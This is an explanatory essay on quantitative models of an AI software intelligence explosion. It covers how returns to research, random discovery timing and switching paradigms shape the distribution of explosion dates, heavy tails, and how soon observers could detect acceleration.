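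METR writes that the forecast could prove wrong if progress hits a wall. This might happen if, among other things, there were no architectural breakthroughs and AI companies found nothing new worth spending resources on. METR lists four things that companies have already scaled up: initial training on large datasets, training on human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents, and computation at the time of use. It argues that one or two more could keep progress going. On this account, the smooth historical trend comes partly from a succession of new methods, and holding β constant means assuming that new methods will keep arriving.

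### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) came before all of these. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe a loop in which better AI automates more tasks, which attracts investment and speeds up hardware and software progress, which produces better AI. In the model, software improves according to a research equation with diminishing returns. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* summarises the main result as AI going from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

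The Full Takeoff Model assumes that current algorithms could produce human-level AI if trained with enough computing power, which Davidson put at 10^36 operations. Better software reduces the hardware needed. The model can therefore represent a breakthrough only as a reduction in the compute required, even if the breakthrough actually changed how fast later improvements came.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) places a similar loop inside a model of the whole economy. The user sets the returns to research and development. An optional extension makes investors uncertain only about how much effective compute it takes to automate a given share of work, and they adjust their spending as they gradually learn the answer. They face no uncertainty about whether the returns to software research will change. Epoch AI acknowledges that measuring algorithmic progress along a single dimension misses how the value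 of an improvement varies with the scale of computation.

### When the bottleneck moves

Returns can change as automation proceeds, even if every parameter stays constant. In the AI Futures Model, further gains in coding add less and less to research progress once experiment compute is scarce. Tadepalli works out a related effect in a model where AI research consists of many tasks, none of which can fully replace another.

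Software progress does two things in his model. It raises efficiency, the research output from a unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, and it raises capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all. When the software level rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more output on one task makes up for less on another. An explosion with fixed hardware and staff requires both

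- efficiency returns: λη/β > 1
- capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The lower of the two acts as r in the long run. If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, the tasks left to humans slow everything else down. In the opposite case, a fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency returns and 3.45 for capability returns. When he samples the uncertain inputs, efficiency returns exceed 1 in 56% of draws and capability returns in 85%, but both exceed 1 in only 49%. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since the data are weak and cover different periods. The 49% is close to Lifland's 38%, but that doesn't confirm it, because Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute, full automation and better-than-human research taste, which drives explosions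 in the AI Futures Model.

Before the long run, returns in Tadepalli's model are roughly a weighted average of the two values, and the weights change as automation proceeds. The following path, calculated from his formula, assumes efficiency returns of 0.9, capability returns of 3.45 and a σ of 0.61, which is his central value. It also assumes that AI systems can do half of all research tasks and supply ten times as much labour as the human staff.

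| AI labour relative to human staff | Tasks only humans can do | Returns at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 50% | 2.3 |
| 30 times | 10% | 1.1 |
| 100 times | 1.6% | 0.9 |

At first the human tasks are the bottleneck, and automating them brings large gains. Once few of these tasks are left, the supply of AI labour limits research, and that supply grows too slowly to sustain acceleration. Most of the fall in returns happens while efficiency triples, which would take about 14 months at Tadepalli's central estimate of recent progress, and less during an acceleration. An observer who tracked only total research input and the software level would see returns fall from 2.3 to below 1 within a few years and might well conclude that a paradigm had run out, even though the model's equations had not changed.

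Returns can also rise because AI systems take on a larger share of the research. They start near zero because improving AI labour adds little to total research while that labour is still small beside the human staff. A rise in returns around the time of a new training method therefore does not prove that the method improved the returns to research.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If a paradigm has run out, its successor could restore high returns at a random date. If the bottleneck has moved to efficiency, only faster efficiency gains will restore acceleration, even after the last human tasks are automated. Measuring efficiency returns and capability returns separately could distinguish the two explanations, because a new regime changes at least one of these returns, while a moving bottleneck changes neither. But the estimates of efficiency progress that Tadepalli combines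 range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year, so for now even a large change in regime could go unnoticed.

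## A random explosion date under constant returns

In the models described so far, chance affects only the inputs, so each run gives a single date for any explosion. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) also make the timing of each discovery random, but keep the returns parameter, r, constant. Their model therefore shows how much uncertainty this random timing adds on its own, without any switch in r. As an early warning against precise dates, they cite Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who in 1960 fitted an explosive growth equation to two thousand years of world population data. The equation predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026.

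### How the process works

Progress in this model comes as separate improvements. Each one multiplies the software level, A, by some factor above 1, and then a random wait begins for the next. The average number of improvements per month is

κ × A^(λ−β), where κ is a constant.

This has the same form as the growth rate in the smooth research equation, so if r is above 1, every improvement makes the next one likely to come sooner. Li and colleagues call this a Good process, after I. J. Good.

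The waits follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of an improvement arriving tomorrow does not depend on how long researchers have already waited. These waits vary widely. A wait with a mean of 4.5 months has a 39% chance of lasting less than half that time and a 14% chance of lasting more than nine months.

If every improvement doubles A and the values come from the 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues, the average waits are 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on. The explosion time is the sum of the actual waits and averages 19 months, the same as the fixed date in the smooth calculation. The 17 months for nine doublings also becomes an average. Most of the uncertainty comes from the earliest improvements, because their waits are the longest. The first wait accounts for 42% of the variance in the explosion time, and the first three together account for 80%.

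### Why the threshold stays at 1

Randomness affects the date of an explosion but not whether one happens. When r is above 1, the average wait shrinks by a constant factor at each step, so the average waits have a finite sum and the model is certain to explode. When r is at or below 1, each wait is on average at least as long as the one before. Infinitely many waits would then fit into a finite time only if the draws kept getting luckier forever, which has probability zero.

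Li and colleagues prove this for any distribution of improvement sizes, provided that the sizes are independent and every improvement raises A. If r is below 1, even a huge early breakthrough does not get around the threshold, because it raises A to a level where further improvements take longer to find.

The proof also shows that the model never explodes if the rate of improvements levels off at any finite value, for example because progress runs into physical limits.

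### Small steps and large jumps

The spread of the dates depends on the size of the improvements. To compare sizes, Li and colleagues hold the initial average pace of progress constant, so larger improvements arrive less often. The table gives their results for r = 1.39.

| Size of each improvement | Average wait for the first | Mean explosion time | 5–95% range | Chance of explosion within 12 months |
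|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | practically zero |
| 10% | 19 days | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 4.5 months | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 15 months | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

When progress consists of many 1% improvements, good and bad luck average out, and the explosion date stays close to the 16.65 months that the smooth equation gives from the same initial pace. Tenfold jumps spread the date over more than four years. They also delay it on average, because research speeds up only when an improvement arrives, and the first tenfold jump takes an average of 15 months. Small improvements would have been speeding up research throughout that time.

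Yet tenfold jumps also give the highest chance of an explosion within a year. One early jump multiplies the rate of further improvements by about 2.5, and two in quick succession multiply it by six. Ranking the four cases by the mean alone therefore gives the wrong order for anyone worried about an early explosion. The differences in months depend on holding the initial pace constant, but the standard deviation as a share of the mean does not. It is 4% for 1% improvements and 65% for tenfold jumps.

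Experiments on language models give some idea of which sizes are realistic. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed individual design changes from a small Transformer and measured how much extra computation it then needed to perform equally well. Most changes reduced computation by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. By contrast, the move from the LSTM to the Transformer supplied a factor of 352 in the 3,360-fold efficiency gain that they reconstruct for 2017 to 2023.

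The Transformer's advantage, which looks far larger than any jump in the table, depends on the scale of computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at about 77-fold for the amounts of computation in use in 2017. With hardware fixed, as in a software intelligence explosion, a similar discovery would provide only the part of its gain available at the existing scale.

Shah and colleagues argue that large jumps are rare in heavily optimised fields, except for large paradigm shifts. When researchers divide a problem into many parts, either overall progress is a sum of many small contributions, or the unsolved parts limit what any one solution can add. The most plausible combination therefore seems to be small steps within a paradigm and occasional jumps between paradigms. If 1% improvements supplied half of the initial pace and tenfold jumps the other half, the formulas of Li and colleagues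 would give a mean of about 20 months and a standard deviation of 37% of the mean. This is close to the result for doublings, so the doublings row is a reasonable summary even if few real improvements are doublings.

### Forecasts that never sharpen

In this model, uncertainty about the explosion date shrinks in absolute terms as the explosion approaches, but not relative to the time remaining. Each improvement speeds up everything that follows by the same factor, so the process that remains behaves like a faster copy of the original.

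For doublings, the remaining time until the explosion always averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 5–95% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. That range is about 10 to 32 months when the expected doubling time is 4.5 months, and about 26 to 85 days when it is 12 days. Observing the process can improve an estimate of r, but future waiting times would still be random.

A response that takes twelve months to prepare has at least a 95% chance of being ready in time only if preparation starts while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The example begins at 4.5 months, so the chance is below 95% even if preparation starts on the first day.

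### Two kinds of long wait

If r is known, a very late explosion is extremely unlikely. The usual cause would be a single slow improvement at the start, and the probability of a long, exponentially distributed wait falls by a constant factor per unit of time. For doublings, each further 4.5 months eventually cuts the chance that the explosion has not yet happened by 63%. Under the formula that Li and colleagues derive, the chance of waiting more than five years is about 1 in 7,000.

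Uncertainty about r has a much larger effect. Suppose r has a fixed value that nobody knows. At the same initial pace and with β at 1.01, the smooth equation gives an explosion time of about

6.4 months / (r − 1).

The explosion takes under 17 months if r is 1.39, more than five years if r is 1.1, and more than fifty years if r is 1.01. It takes longer than five years if r lies between 1 and 1.107, and longer than ten years if r lies between 1 and 1.054. The second interval is half as wide, so r is about half as likely to fall inside it. In general, the chance of waiting longer than t falls only as 1/t, which is a heavy tail.

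Such a slow decline makes the mean wait infinite, even though every r above 1 leads to an explosion. Waits of 10 to 20 years are about half as likely as waits of 5 to 10 years but twice as long, so they add about as much to the mean. Waits of 20 to 40 years add about the same amount again, as does each later doubling. This requires r to have some real chance of lying arbitrarily close to 1. A forecaster who ruled out values between 1 and 1.05 would get a finite mean.

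Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, traced the long upper tail in warming forecasts to a similar formula. Warming is proportional to 1/(1 − f), where f is the strength of the climate feedbacks, so when f is close to 1, a small uncertainty about f produces a large uncertainty about warming (RealClimate, 2007).

To illustrate the size of the effect, Li and colleagues use a 90% interval for r of 0.73 to 2.09, one of three that Chan and colleagues quote for different subfields of AI. They fit a log-normal distribution to it, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1, the median explosion time is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. With r known to be 1.39, the chance of waiting more than five years was 1 in 7,000.

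The 15% depends heavily on the estimate of r. Repeating the calculation with the interval of 1.07 to 3.21 that Tadepalli lists for language models lowers it to about 3%. Using his own simulations instead raises it to about 20%. In those simulations, the lower of the efficiency and capability returns, which governs the long run, has a median of 0.99 and a 95% interval of 0.44 to 2.21. The 20% comes from a log-normal distribution matched to those figures.

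Powerful AI could arrive long before the explosion time. When r is barely above 1, progress is almost exponential, and at one doubling every 4.5 months the software level still rises about 10,000-fold in five years. For most practical purposes, when AI systems reach a chosen level of ability would matter more than when the equation reaches infinity. The infinite mean is mainly a reason to report medians and probabilities instead of an expected date.

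### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to detect the onset of an intelligence explosion. Li and colleagues work out how soon this would be possible under very favourable conditions. Their observer sees every improvement as it arrives and knows the initial rate of arrival. The observer also knows that either improvements keep arriving at that rate or each one has raised the rate by a known factor since the beginning. After a preset number of improvements, the observer decides between the two.

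The next table shows how many improvements the observer needs to keep the rates of false alarms and missed explosions each at or below 5%. The last three columns assume that progress really is accelerating.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Pace by then, relative to the start | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7 times | 10.1 months |
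| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 3 times | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 11 times | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 89 times | 8 days |

For doublings, the observer can be confident only after progress has become eleven times as fast. Such a large change is hard to see because there are only nine waits to look at, and exponential waits vary so much that a few short ones could easily be luck. When the observer can first be confident, the time left has a 5–95% range of 0.85 to 2.8 months.

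Smaller improvements give earlier warning because they supply more data for the same amount of progress. The evidence grows roughly as the cube of the number of improvements, since each new wait adds to the total and differs more than the last from what steady growth would predict. If improvements are a tenth as large, measured in doublings, the observer therefore needs only about 4.6 times as many to decide, which amounts to less than half as much software progress.

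Real observers would have a harder task. If the initial rate is unknown, Li and colleagues expect the test to need about 59% more improvements, though they have not proved it. If the strength of the acceleration is unknown, no fixed number is always enough, because the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak. Improvements are also hard to count because some may turn out to be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three of 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts because of a sign error, a day after publishing them.

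However, the limit applies only to someone who relies on the timing of improvements. A company can also measure the share of its research that AI systems do and how much this speeds up its projects. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives a separate reason to prefer such measurements. Its model, which has no randomness, compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. Progress becomes self-amplifying when the ratio of the first to the second exceeds 1.

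As the ratio passes 1, the amplification grows smoothly from zero, so at first it looks like ordinary acceleration. Extra computing power can also produce fast progress while the ratio is still below 1. Burtsev concludes that observers should estimate both quantities over successive generations of AI systems, because the slope of a benchmark curve cannot show whether the ratio has passed 1. This seems a better way to monitor progress than waiting for nine doublings.

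### What constant returns leave out

Li and colleagues do not present their figures as forecasts. The size of an improvement is a free parameter with no direct counterpart in data, and the model leaves out limits on computing power and training data. In the model, each improvement also speeds up research immediately. With any fixed delay before deployment, there would be no explosion time. Ord similarly finds that a singularity requires the time between rounds of improvement to shrink towards zero.

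The independence of the waits is another strong assumption. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) describes a model in which improving one component shifts the search to another, where fresh gains are available, so breakthroughs come in cascades separated by long periods of stasis. If AI research behaves like this, the explosion time would probably be less predictable than the table suggests. An observer who assumed independent waits could also mistake a cascade for the start of an explosion.

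The assumption that r is constant matters most when paradigms change. Li and colleagues state that their robustness results do not extend to returns that vary over time. The 1/t tail, for example, arises because a process that starts with r just above 1 keeps that value forever, and switching regimes could make the tail thinner or heavier. An explosion is also no longer certain if a new regime can bring r below 1 before the explosion time.

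The detection test also does not cover a switch that happens partway through, because it assumes that any acceleration began with the first recorded improvement. Someone watching for a new regime would not know which improvement to start from and would probably repeat the test after each one. Each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm, so the 5% error rate would no longer hold. Li and colleagues leave detection with an unknown onset as an open problem.

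## A worked model with returns that switch at random

No published takeoff model seems to let the returns parameter, r, switch at random. The nearest, by Li and colleagues, has discoveries at random times but keeps r constant. This section builds a switching model as an illustration, not a forecast. In it, the ratio of each software doubling time to the last is random. This replaces the constant-r calculation's single explosion time of 19 months with a wide distribution, which has an infinite mean in some versions of the model.

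### One draw per doubling

When r is constant, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Call this ratio Y. In the switching model, Y has two possible values:

- In the fast regime, λ − β is 0.39, the value Chan and colleagues use, so Y is 0.763.
- In the slow regime, λ − β is −0.39, so Y is 1.310.

If β stays at 1.01, r is 1.39 in the fast regime and 0.61 in the slow one. After every doubling, chance picks the regime that sets the length of the next. It picks the fast regime with probability p and the slow one with probability 1 − p. (This p has nothing to do with the labour exponent p in the Forethought simulation.)

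The first doubling takes 4.5 months. If the next four draws are fast, slow, slow and fast, the next four doublings take 3.4, 4.5, 5.9 and 4.5 months. The two values of Y are reciprocals, so one slow draw exactly cancels one fast draw. The explosion time is the sum of all the doubling times:

T = 4.5 × (1 + Y₁ + Y₁Y₂ + Y₁Y₂Y₃ + …) months

If every draw is fast, T is 19 months. No run can explode sooner, whatever p is.

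After the first doubling, the rest of the takeoff is a fresh copy of the whole process with every length multiplied by Y₁. So T has the same distribution as 4.5 + Y × T′, where T′ is an independent copy of T. Mathematicians call such a quantity a perpetuity, a name that *Perpetuities with thin tails, revisited* (2009) traces to insurance mathematics. *A note on the Kesten–Grincevičius–Goldie theorem* (2015) mentions that the same equation is used in finance, in models where the volatility of prices changes over time. Li and colleagues also write their explosion time as a perpetuity, but in their model Y is always below 1 when an explosion happens, whereas the switching model lets Y exceed 1.

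### When an explosion is certain

Over many doublings, the doubling time shrinks if the average of log Y is negative. The logarithm matters because each doubling time is the previous one multiplied by Y. With p at 0.7, the average of log Y is −0.108, so a typical doubling takes about 10% less time than the last. Random variation can hide this trend for a while, but by the law of large numbers the trend eventually dominates. The doubling times then shrink roughly geometrically, so their sum is finite. An explosion is therefore certain, although 30% of the draws have an r far below 1.

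For these two regimes, the average of log Y is negative whenever p is above one half. If p is one half or less, the sum is infinite and no run explodes, even one that starts with a long series of fast draws. Tadepalli's version of the research equation explains this threshold in terms of r. Each extra percent of cumulative research, net of duplicated work, raises the growth rate of the software level by r − 1 percent, so if β stays the same, progress accelerates in the long run when r averages more than 1.

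That average gives every doubling equal weight, however long it takes. With p at 0.7, slow draws account for 30% of the doublings after the first but 42% of the expected time. With p at 0.6, they account for 40% of the doublings and 53% of the expected time. Someone who sampled this process once a year could therefore find it in the slow regime more often than not, and wrongly conclude that it would never explode.

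A forecaster could simplify the model by holding λ − β constant at its average, which is 0.156 when p is 0.7. This gives an explosion time of 44 months, close to the switching model's median of about 48 months, so the simplification works quite well for a typical run. But the switching model's mean is 62 months, with a standard deviation of 56 months, because some runs take far longer.

### Why the late tail is a power law

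Suppose p is 0.7. The chance that the doubling time ever rises to 1.31 times its starting value is then 0.3/0.7, or 3 in 7, which is the standard result for a gambler who wins more often than he loses. The chance that it ever rises by two factors of 1.31 is (3/7)². A doubling that lasts more than a year requires four such factors, which would take the doubling time from 4.5 to 13.3 months. The chance of that is (3/7)⁴, or about 3%. It is 20% if p is 0.6 and 45% if p is 0.55.

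Each further step multiplies the length of the delay by one constant and its probability by another, so the delay grows exponentially while its probability falls exponentially. Together these produce a power law. The chance that the explosion takes longer than t falls roughly as 1/t^k, where k is the tail exponent. A smaller k means a heavier tail.

The general result is the Kesten–Goldie theorem. Kesten first proved it, Grincevičius rediscovered it, and Goldie extended it to other random equations, according to Kevei (2016), in *Implicit renewal theory in the arithmetic case*. The theorem gives k as the positive number that solves

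E[Y^k] = 1,

where E stands for the average over the possible values of Y. Large values of Y count for more as k rises, so the average eventually reaches 1 if Y can exceed 1 at all. In the two-regime model the solution is

k = ln(p / (1 − p)) / 0.270,

where 0.270 is the logarithm of 1.310. This agrees with the gambler's odds.

If Y can never exceed 1, the tail is no heavier than exponential, so it does not follow a power law. Hitczenko (2011), in *On tails of perpetuities*, credits this bound to Goldie and Grübel. In the constant-r model of Li and colleagues, Y never exceeds 1. Even a small chance of a slow regime therefore changes the type of tail, though if the chance is very small, k is large and few forecasters would notice the tail.

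The results in the table depend heavily on p. The means and exponents are exact apart from rounding, but the medians and probabilities come from an approximation that treats the doublings as a continuous process.

| Chance of a fast draw, p | Tail exponent, k | Median explosion time | Mean explosion time | Chance of more than 10 years | Chance of more than 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no power law | 19 months | 19 months | 0 | 0 |
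| 0.7 | 3.1 | 4 years | 62 months | 8% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 9 years | 21 years | 45% | 6% |
| 0.55 | 0.74 | 23 years | infinite | 75% | 30% |

The mean is finite only if k is above 1, which requires p to be above 0.57. The variance is finite only if k is above 2, which requires p to be above 0.63. With p at 0.6, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so the average of a thousand simulated takeoffs would still depend heavily on the few longest ones.

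With p at 0.55, a typical doubling takes 2.7% less time than the last, so every run explodes. But the ordinary average of Y is 1.009, slightly above 1, so the expected length of each successive doubling grows even though the length shrinks towards zero in every run. This happens because a shrinking share of very unlucky runs has doublings long enough to dominate the average.

### Two refinements to the power law

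The usual form of the theorem requires that the possible values of log Y are not all whole multiples of a single number. The two-regime model breaks this condition because log Y is always 0.270 or −0.270. Kevei shows that in this case the tail still falls as 1/t^k, but with an extra factor that oscillates as t grows, returning to the same value each time t rises by 31%.

Kevei's example is the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 ducats if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The chance of winning more than x falls as 1/x on average, but it drops in steps at powers of two, so its product with x keeps swinging between 1 and 2. The swings in the switching model are bounded too. Since the chance of waiting longer than t can't rise with t, the factor's highest value is at most p/(1 − p) times its lowest, or 2.3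 times when p is 0.7. The oscillation is an artefact of choosing two exactly reciprocal multipliers. It doesn't affect which averages are finite, and it would disappear if Y varied continuously.

The timing of discoveries can also be random. Suppose the length of each doubling is exponentially distributed, as in the model of Li and colleagues, with the switching model's value as its mean. When p is 0.7, the overall mean stays at 62 months and the standard deviation rises only from 56 to 58 months. The exponent k does not change, because under the theorem it depends on the multipliers as long as the added lengths are not too heavy-tailed. Li and colleagues get a standard deviation of 7 months when r stays at 1.39 and only the waits are random. Switching therefore adds far more uncertainty than the random timing of discoveries.

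Heavy-tailed waits between discoveries could change the tail of the explosion time. According to *The Intrinsic Instability of Financial Markets* (2015), Grincevičius and Grey showed that if the added term in such an equation has a power-law tail, the total can inherit that tail's exponent. If some waits had a tail exponent of 1.5, for instance, the explosion time could have that exponent too, even with p at 0.7.

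### Regimes that last several doublings

Drawing a new regime after every doubling is unrealistic if regimes correspond to paradigms. If each regime instead lasts for m doublings before the next draw, the doubling time is multiplied by Y^m over a whole regime. The equation for the tail exponent becomes E[(Y^m)^k] = 1, so k is divided by m.

Kevei's version of the theorem allows the time spent in a regime to depend on how much the regime changes the doubling time, as it does here, since slow regimes last longer in months. The table keeps p at 0.7 throughout.

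| Doublings per regime, m | Tail exponent, k | Mean explosion time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 62 months |
| 2 | 1.6 | 112 months |
| 3 | 1.04 | 77 years |
| 4 | 0.78 | infinite |

Every row has the same long-run share of fast doublings, 70%, and the same average r. Only the order of fast and slow doublings differs. Slow doublings cause more delay when they come in groups than when they are scattered among fast ones, because no fast doubling interrupts the growth of the doubling time. After four slow draws in a row, a doubling takes 13.3 months, and even if regimes change after every doubling from then on, the expected remaining wait is about 14 years.

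When m rises from 1 to 4, the median explosion time rises from about four years to about five, a smaller change than in the mean. The spread widens much more. The chance of an explosion within two years rises from 6% to about 24%, and the chance of waiting more than ten years from 8% to about 32%. Persistence makes both tails heavier. For example, a run that starts in a fast regime now stays in it long enough to get most of the way to the explosion.

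Regimes of random length make the late tail even heavier. If a regime has a one-in-four chance of ending after each doubling, it lasts four doublings on average, but k is 0.42 instead of 0.78. Very long slow regimes are rare, but they account for most of the tail. A forecaster would therefore need to know how much regime lengths vary as well as their average.

Regimes may also depend on earlier ones, for instance if a field that has just exhausted a good idea tends to have a poor one next. The condition for certain explosion doesn't require independent draws. *The Intrinsic Instability of Financial Markets* describes an extension by Brandt to any stationary and ergodic sequence, meaning one whose statistical pattern doesn't change over time and whose long-run averages converge. If the long-run average of log Y is negative, the sum is still finite. The formula for k, however, needs new calculations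 when the draws are dependent.

The length of a regime is uncertain, but four doublings may be too few. The three breakthroughs in 14 years that Lu and colleagues count are nearly five years apart on average, enough time for about 12 doublings at 4.5 months each. Regimes of 12 doublings would give a k of 0.26 with p at 0.7. This comparison is rough because not every breakthrough changes returns, and new paradigms may arrive faster as research speeds up. Still, it suggests that a takeoff of nine doublings could easily happen within one regime.

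### Does switching make the tails fatter?

Davidson and Houlden expect that adding paradigm shifts to their simulation would fatten both tails of its forecasts. Whether random switching has this effect depends on what the forecaster would otherwise have assumed.

A forecaster who was sure that r would stay at 1.39 would predict an explosion after 19 months, or in a narrow range around 19 months if the waits were random. Compared with this forecast, switching fattens the late tail but not the early one, because the slow regime can only delay the explosion. An earlier date would require a regime with better returns than the present one.

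The Forethought simulation draws its starting r once per run. The equivalent in the two-regime model is to draw the regime once and use it for every doubling. With p at 0.7, there is a 70% chance that all the doublings are fast and a 30% chance that they are all slow. The next table compares this with more frequent draws from the same two regimes.

| When chance picks a regime | Explosion within 2 years | More than 10 years | More than 50 years | Never |
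|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, for the whole run | 70% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Every four doublings | 24% | 32% | 10% | 0 |
| Every doubling | 6% | 8% | 0.1% | 0 |

Switching after every doubling makes both tails much thinner than a single draw does. Lucky and unlucky draws partly cancel, so few runs are as fast as the all-fast case or as slow as the all-slow one. The 30% of runs that never explode under a single draw eventually explode if returns can recover. Switching every four doublings, an intermediate case, leaves the chance of waiting more than ten years almost unchanged but cuts the chance of waiting more than fifty by two thirds.

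The same thing happens with a finite milestone. With a single draw, the first nine doublings take 17 months with probability 70% and 12.6 years with probability 30%, for a mean of 57 months. If each doubling brings a new draw, the mean falls to 31 months. The chance of finishing in 17 months is then only 6%, and the chance of needing 12.6 years is about 1 in 15,000.

Repeated draws make an explosion certain when p is 0.7, but they rule it out when p is 0.4. In the second case, a single draw would give a 40% chance of an explosion at month 19, but over many draws the slow ones outnumber the fast ones. A forecaster who is 60% confident that r is above 1 therefore needs to say whether the 60% describes uncertainty about one lasting value or the share of future regimes with high returns, because the two have very different consequences.

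Switching gives a thinner tail than the 1/t tail of a single uncertain r only if k is above 1, or equivalently, only if the ordinary average of Y is below 1. The two-regime model meets this condition when p is 0.7 and a new regime is drawn after every doubling, but not when p is 0.55, or when p is 0.7 and each regime lasts four doublings.

Li and colleagues' illustrative distribution for r gives a more realistic comparison. If each run keeps a single value of r and β is 1.01, 26% of runs never explode and the mean wait among the rest is infinite. If r were instead redrawn from the same distribution at every doubling, every run would explode, the mean wait would be about 29 months, and k would be about 7.8. The tail would be as heavy as 1/t only if regimes lasted about eight doublings.

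A regime could realistically last eight doublings, which take three years at the present pace. It is therefore hard to say whether replacing Forethought's single draw with repeated draws would make its late tail thinner or thicker. Davidson and Houlden have a better case for wider tails if new paradigms can have returns outside the range of 0.4 to 3.6 from which they draw r. The wider tails would then come from the added extreme values, not from switching itself.

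### A rare regime with very high returns

To produce earlier explosions, the model needs a regime with higher returns than the fast one. Suppose each draw now has a 5% chance of making the next doubling take a quarter as long as the last. Then λ − β is 2, and r is about 3 if β is 1.01. That r is high but within the interval of 1.07 to 3.21 that Tadepalli lists for language models. The probability of an ordinary fast draw falls to 65%, and the probability of a slow draw stays at 30%.

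The earliest possible explosion moves from month 19 to month 6, though that would require every draw to be the rarest one. The chance of an explosion before month 19 rises from zero to about 13%, and the chance of one within a year rises to about 3%. The mean falls from 62 to 46 months. The late tail barely changes, with k going from 3.1 to 3.3, because it depends on long series of slow draws, which a rare fast regime does little to prevent.

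A single draw of this kind divides the next doubling time by four. Every later doubling time is a multiple of that one, so the rest of the takeoff is four times as fast as it would have been after a draw that left the doubling time unchanged, even if every later draw comes from an ordinary regime. A rare regime therefore shortens the takeoff most when it arrives early, and saves little time if the doubling time has already fallen to two weeks.

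The effect is extreme if the rare regime lasts. If it begins right after the first doubling and continues for four more, those four take 34 days, 9 days, 2 days and 13 hours, about six and a half weeks in total. If returns then go back to the original mix of 70% fast and 30% slow draws, the expected remaining time is about a week. Even a slow draw at this point gives a doubling time of only 17 hours.

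This last result is a reason to distrust the model at very high speeds. The model assumes that a regime with poor returns starts at the speed the previous regime reached. But training runs and experiments take time. If each improvement took a few months to speed up research, a regime of very high returns would still bring a great deal of progress, but not four doublings in six weeks.

For early dates, then, a forecaster needs to estimate the chance of an exceptional regime, and the data help little. A regime that appears in 5% of draws would probably be missing from a record of three or four paradigms. Even then, the chance of one appearing in the next nine doublings, which involve eight draws, would be about 34% under these assumptions.

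### What a ceiling does to the tails

Software cannot double forever. If it reaches a ceiling after a fixed number of doublings, the explosion time has no meaning, and the relevant quantity is instead the date software reaches the ceiling. Strictly, this date has no power-law tail, because a finite number of doublings can take only a finite time. But this limit is often too large to be useful in practice. If the ceiling is 44 doublings away, which is the median distance in the Forethought simulation under its stated conversion, the slowest possible run takes about 177,000 years.

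More usefully, every mean becomes finite. The table gives the mean time to reach a ceiling 44 or 88 doublings away.

| Case | No ceiling | Ceiling at 44 doublings | Ceiling at 88 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.7, new draw every doubling | 62 months | 60 months | 62 months |
| p = 0.6, new draw every doubling | 21 years | 11.5 years | 17 years |
| p = 0.55, new draw every doubling | infinite | 20 years | 51 years |
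| p = 0.7, new draw every four doublings | infinite | 30 years | 137 years |

The ceiling hardly matters when the tail is thin, because the last doublings before it add almost nothing to the total. But when k is below 1, the mean depends mainly on where the ceiling is, which is a guess. In the case with persistent regimes, moving the ceiling from 44 to 88 doublings raises the mean from 30 to 137 years, even with returns unchanged.

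The ceiling also limits how much software can improve by a given date. Without a ceiling, some runs have exploded by any date after month 19, so the expected software level at that date is infinite. With a ceiling at 44 doublings, software can improve at most about 18 trillion-fold. A regime of very high returns can then make software reach that limit sooner, but not exceed it.

A hard ceiling like this leaves returns unchanged until the last doubling, which probably makes the fast regimes look too good. If r instead fell steadily in both regimes, as in the Forethought simulation, it would eventually drop below 1 even in the better one. Progress would then slow down in every run, and reaching the ceiling would take very long however lucky the early draws were. The time to a milestone well short of the ceiling would be more informative. One such milestone is 20 doublings, which is about a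 million-fold improvement in software. With constant regimes and a new draw after each doubling, reaching it takes an average of 4 years if p is 0.7 and 8 years if p is 0.55.

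## Explosions that stall and restart

In the switching model, software never stops doubling, so every slow regime eventually ends with a new draw. A real stall might not end as reliably. If a paradigm is exhausted and software stops improving, progress resumes only if something else is still changing.

### What a restart requires

In most takeoff equations, the growth rate of the software level, A, depends only on A, so dA/dt = f(A). Ord's positivity condition for an explosion is that f must be above zero at every level from the starting point upwards. If f falls to zero at some level, A stops there and never resumes growing, because its growth rate depends only on a level that no longer changes. A restart has to come from something outside the equation, such as a chance discovery, new hardware, or a second quantity that keeps changing while A stands still. Ord points out in a note that if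 growth depends on time as well as on A, A can even fall for a while and explode later.

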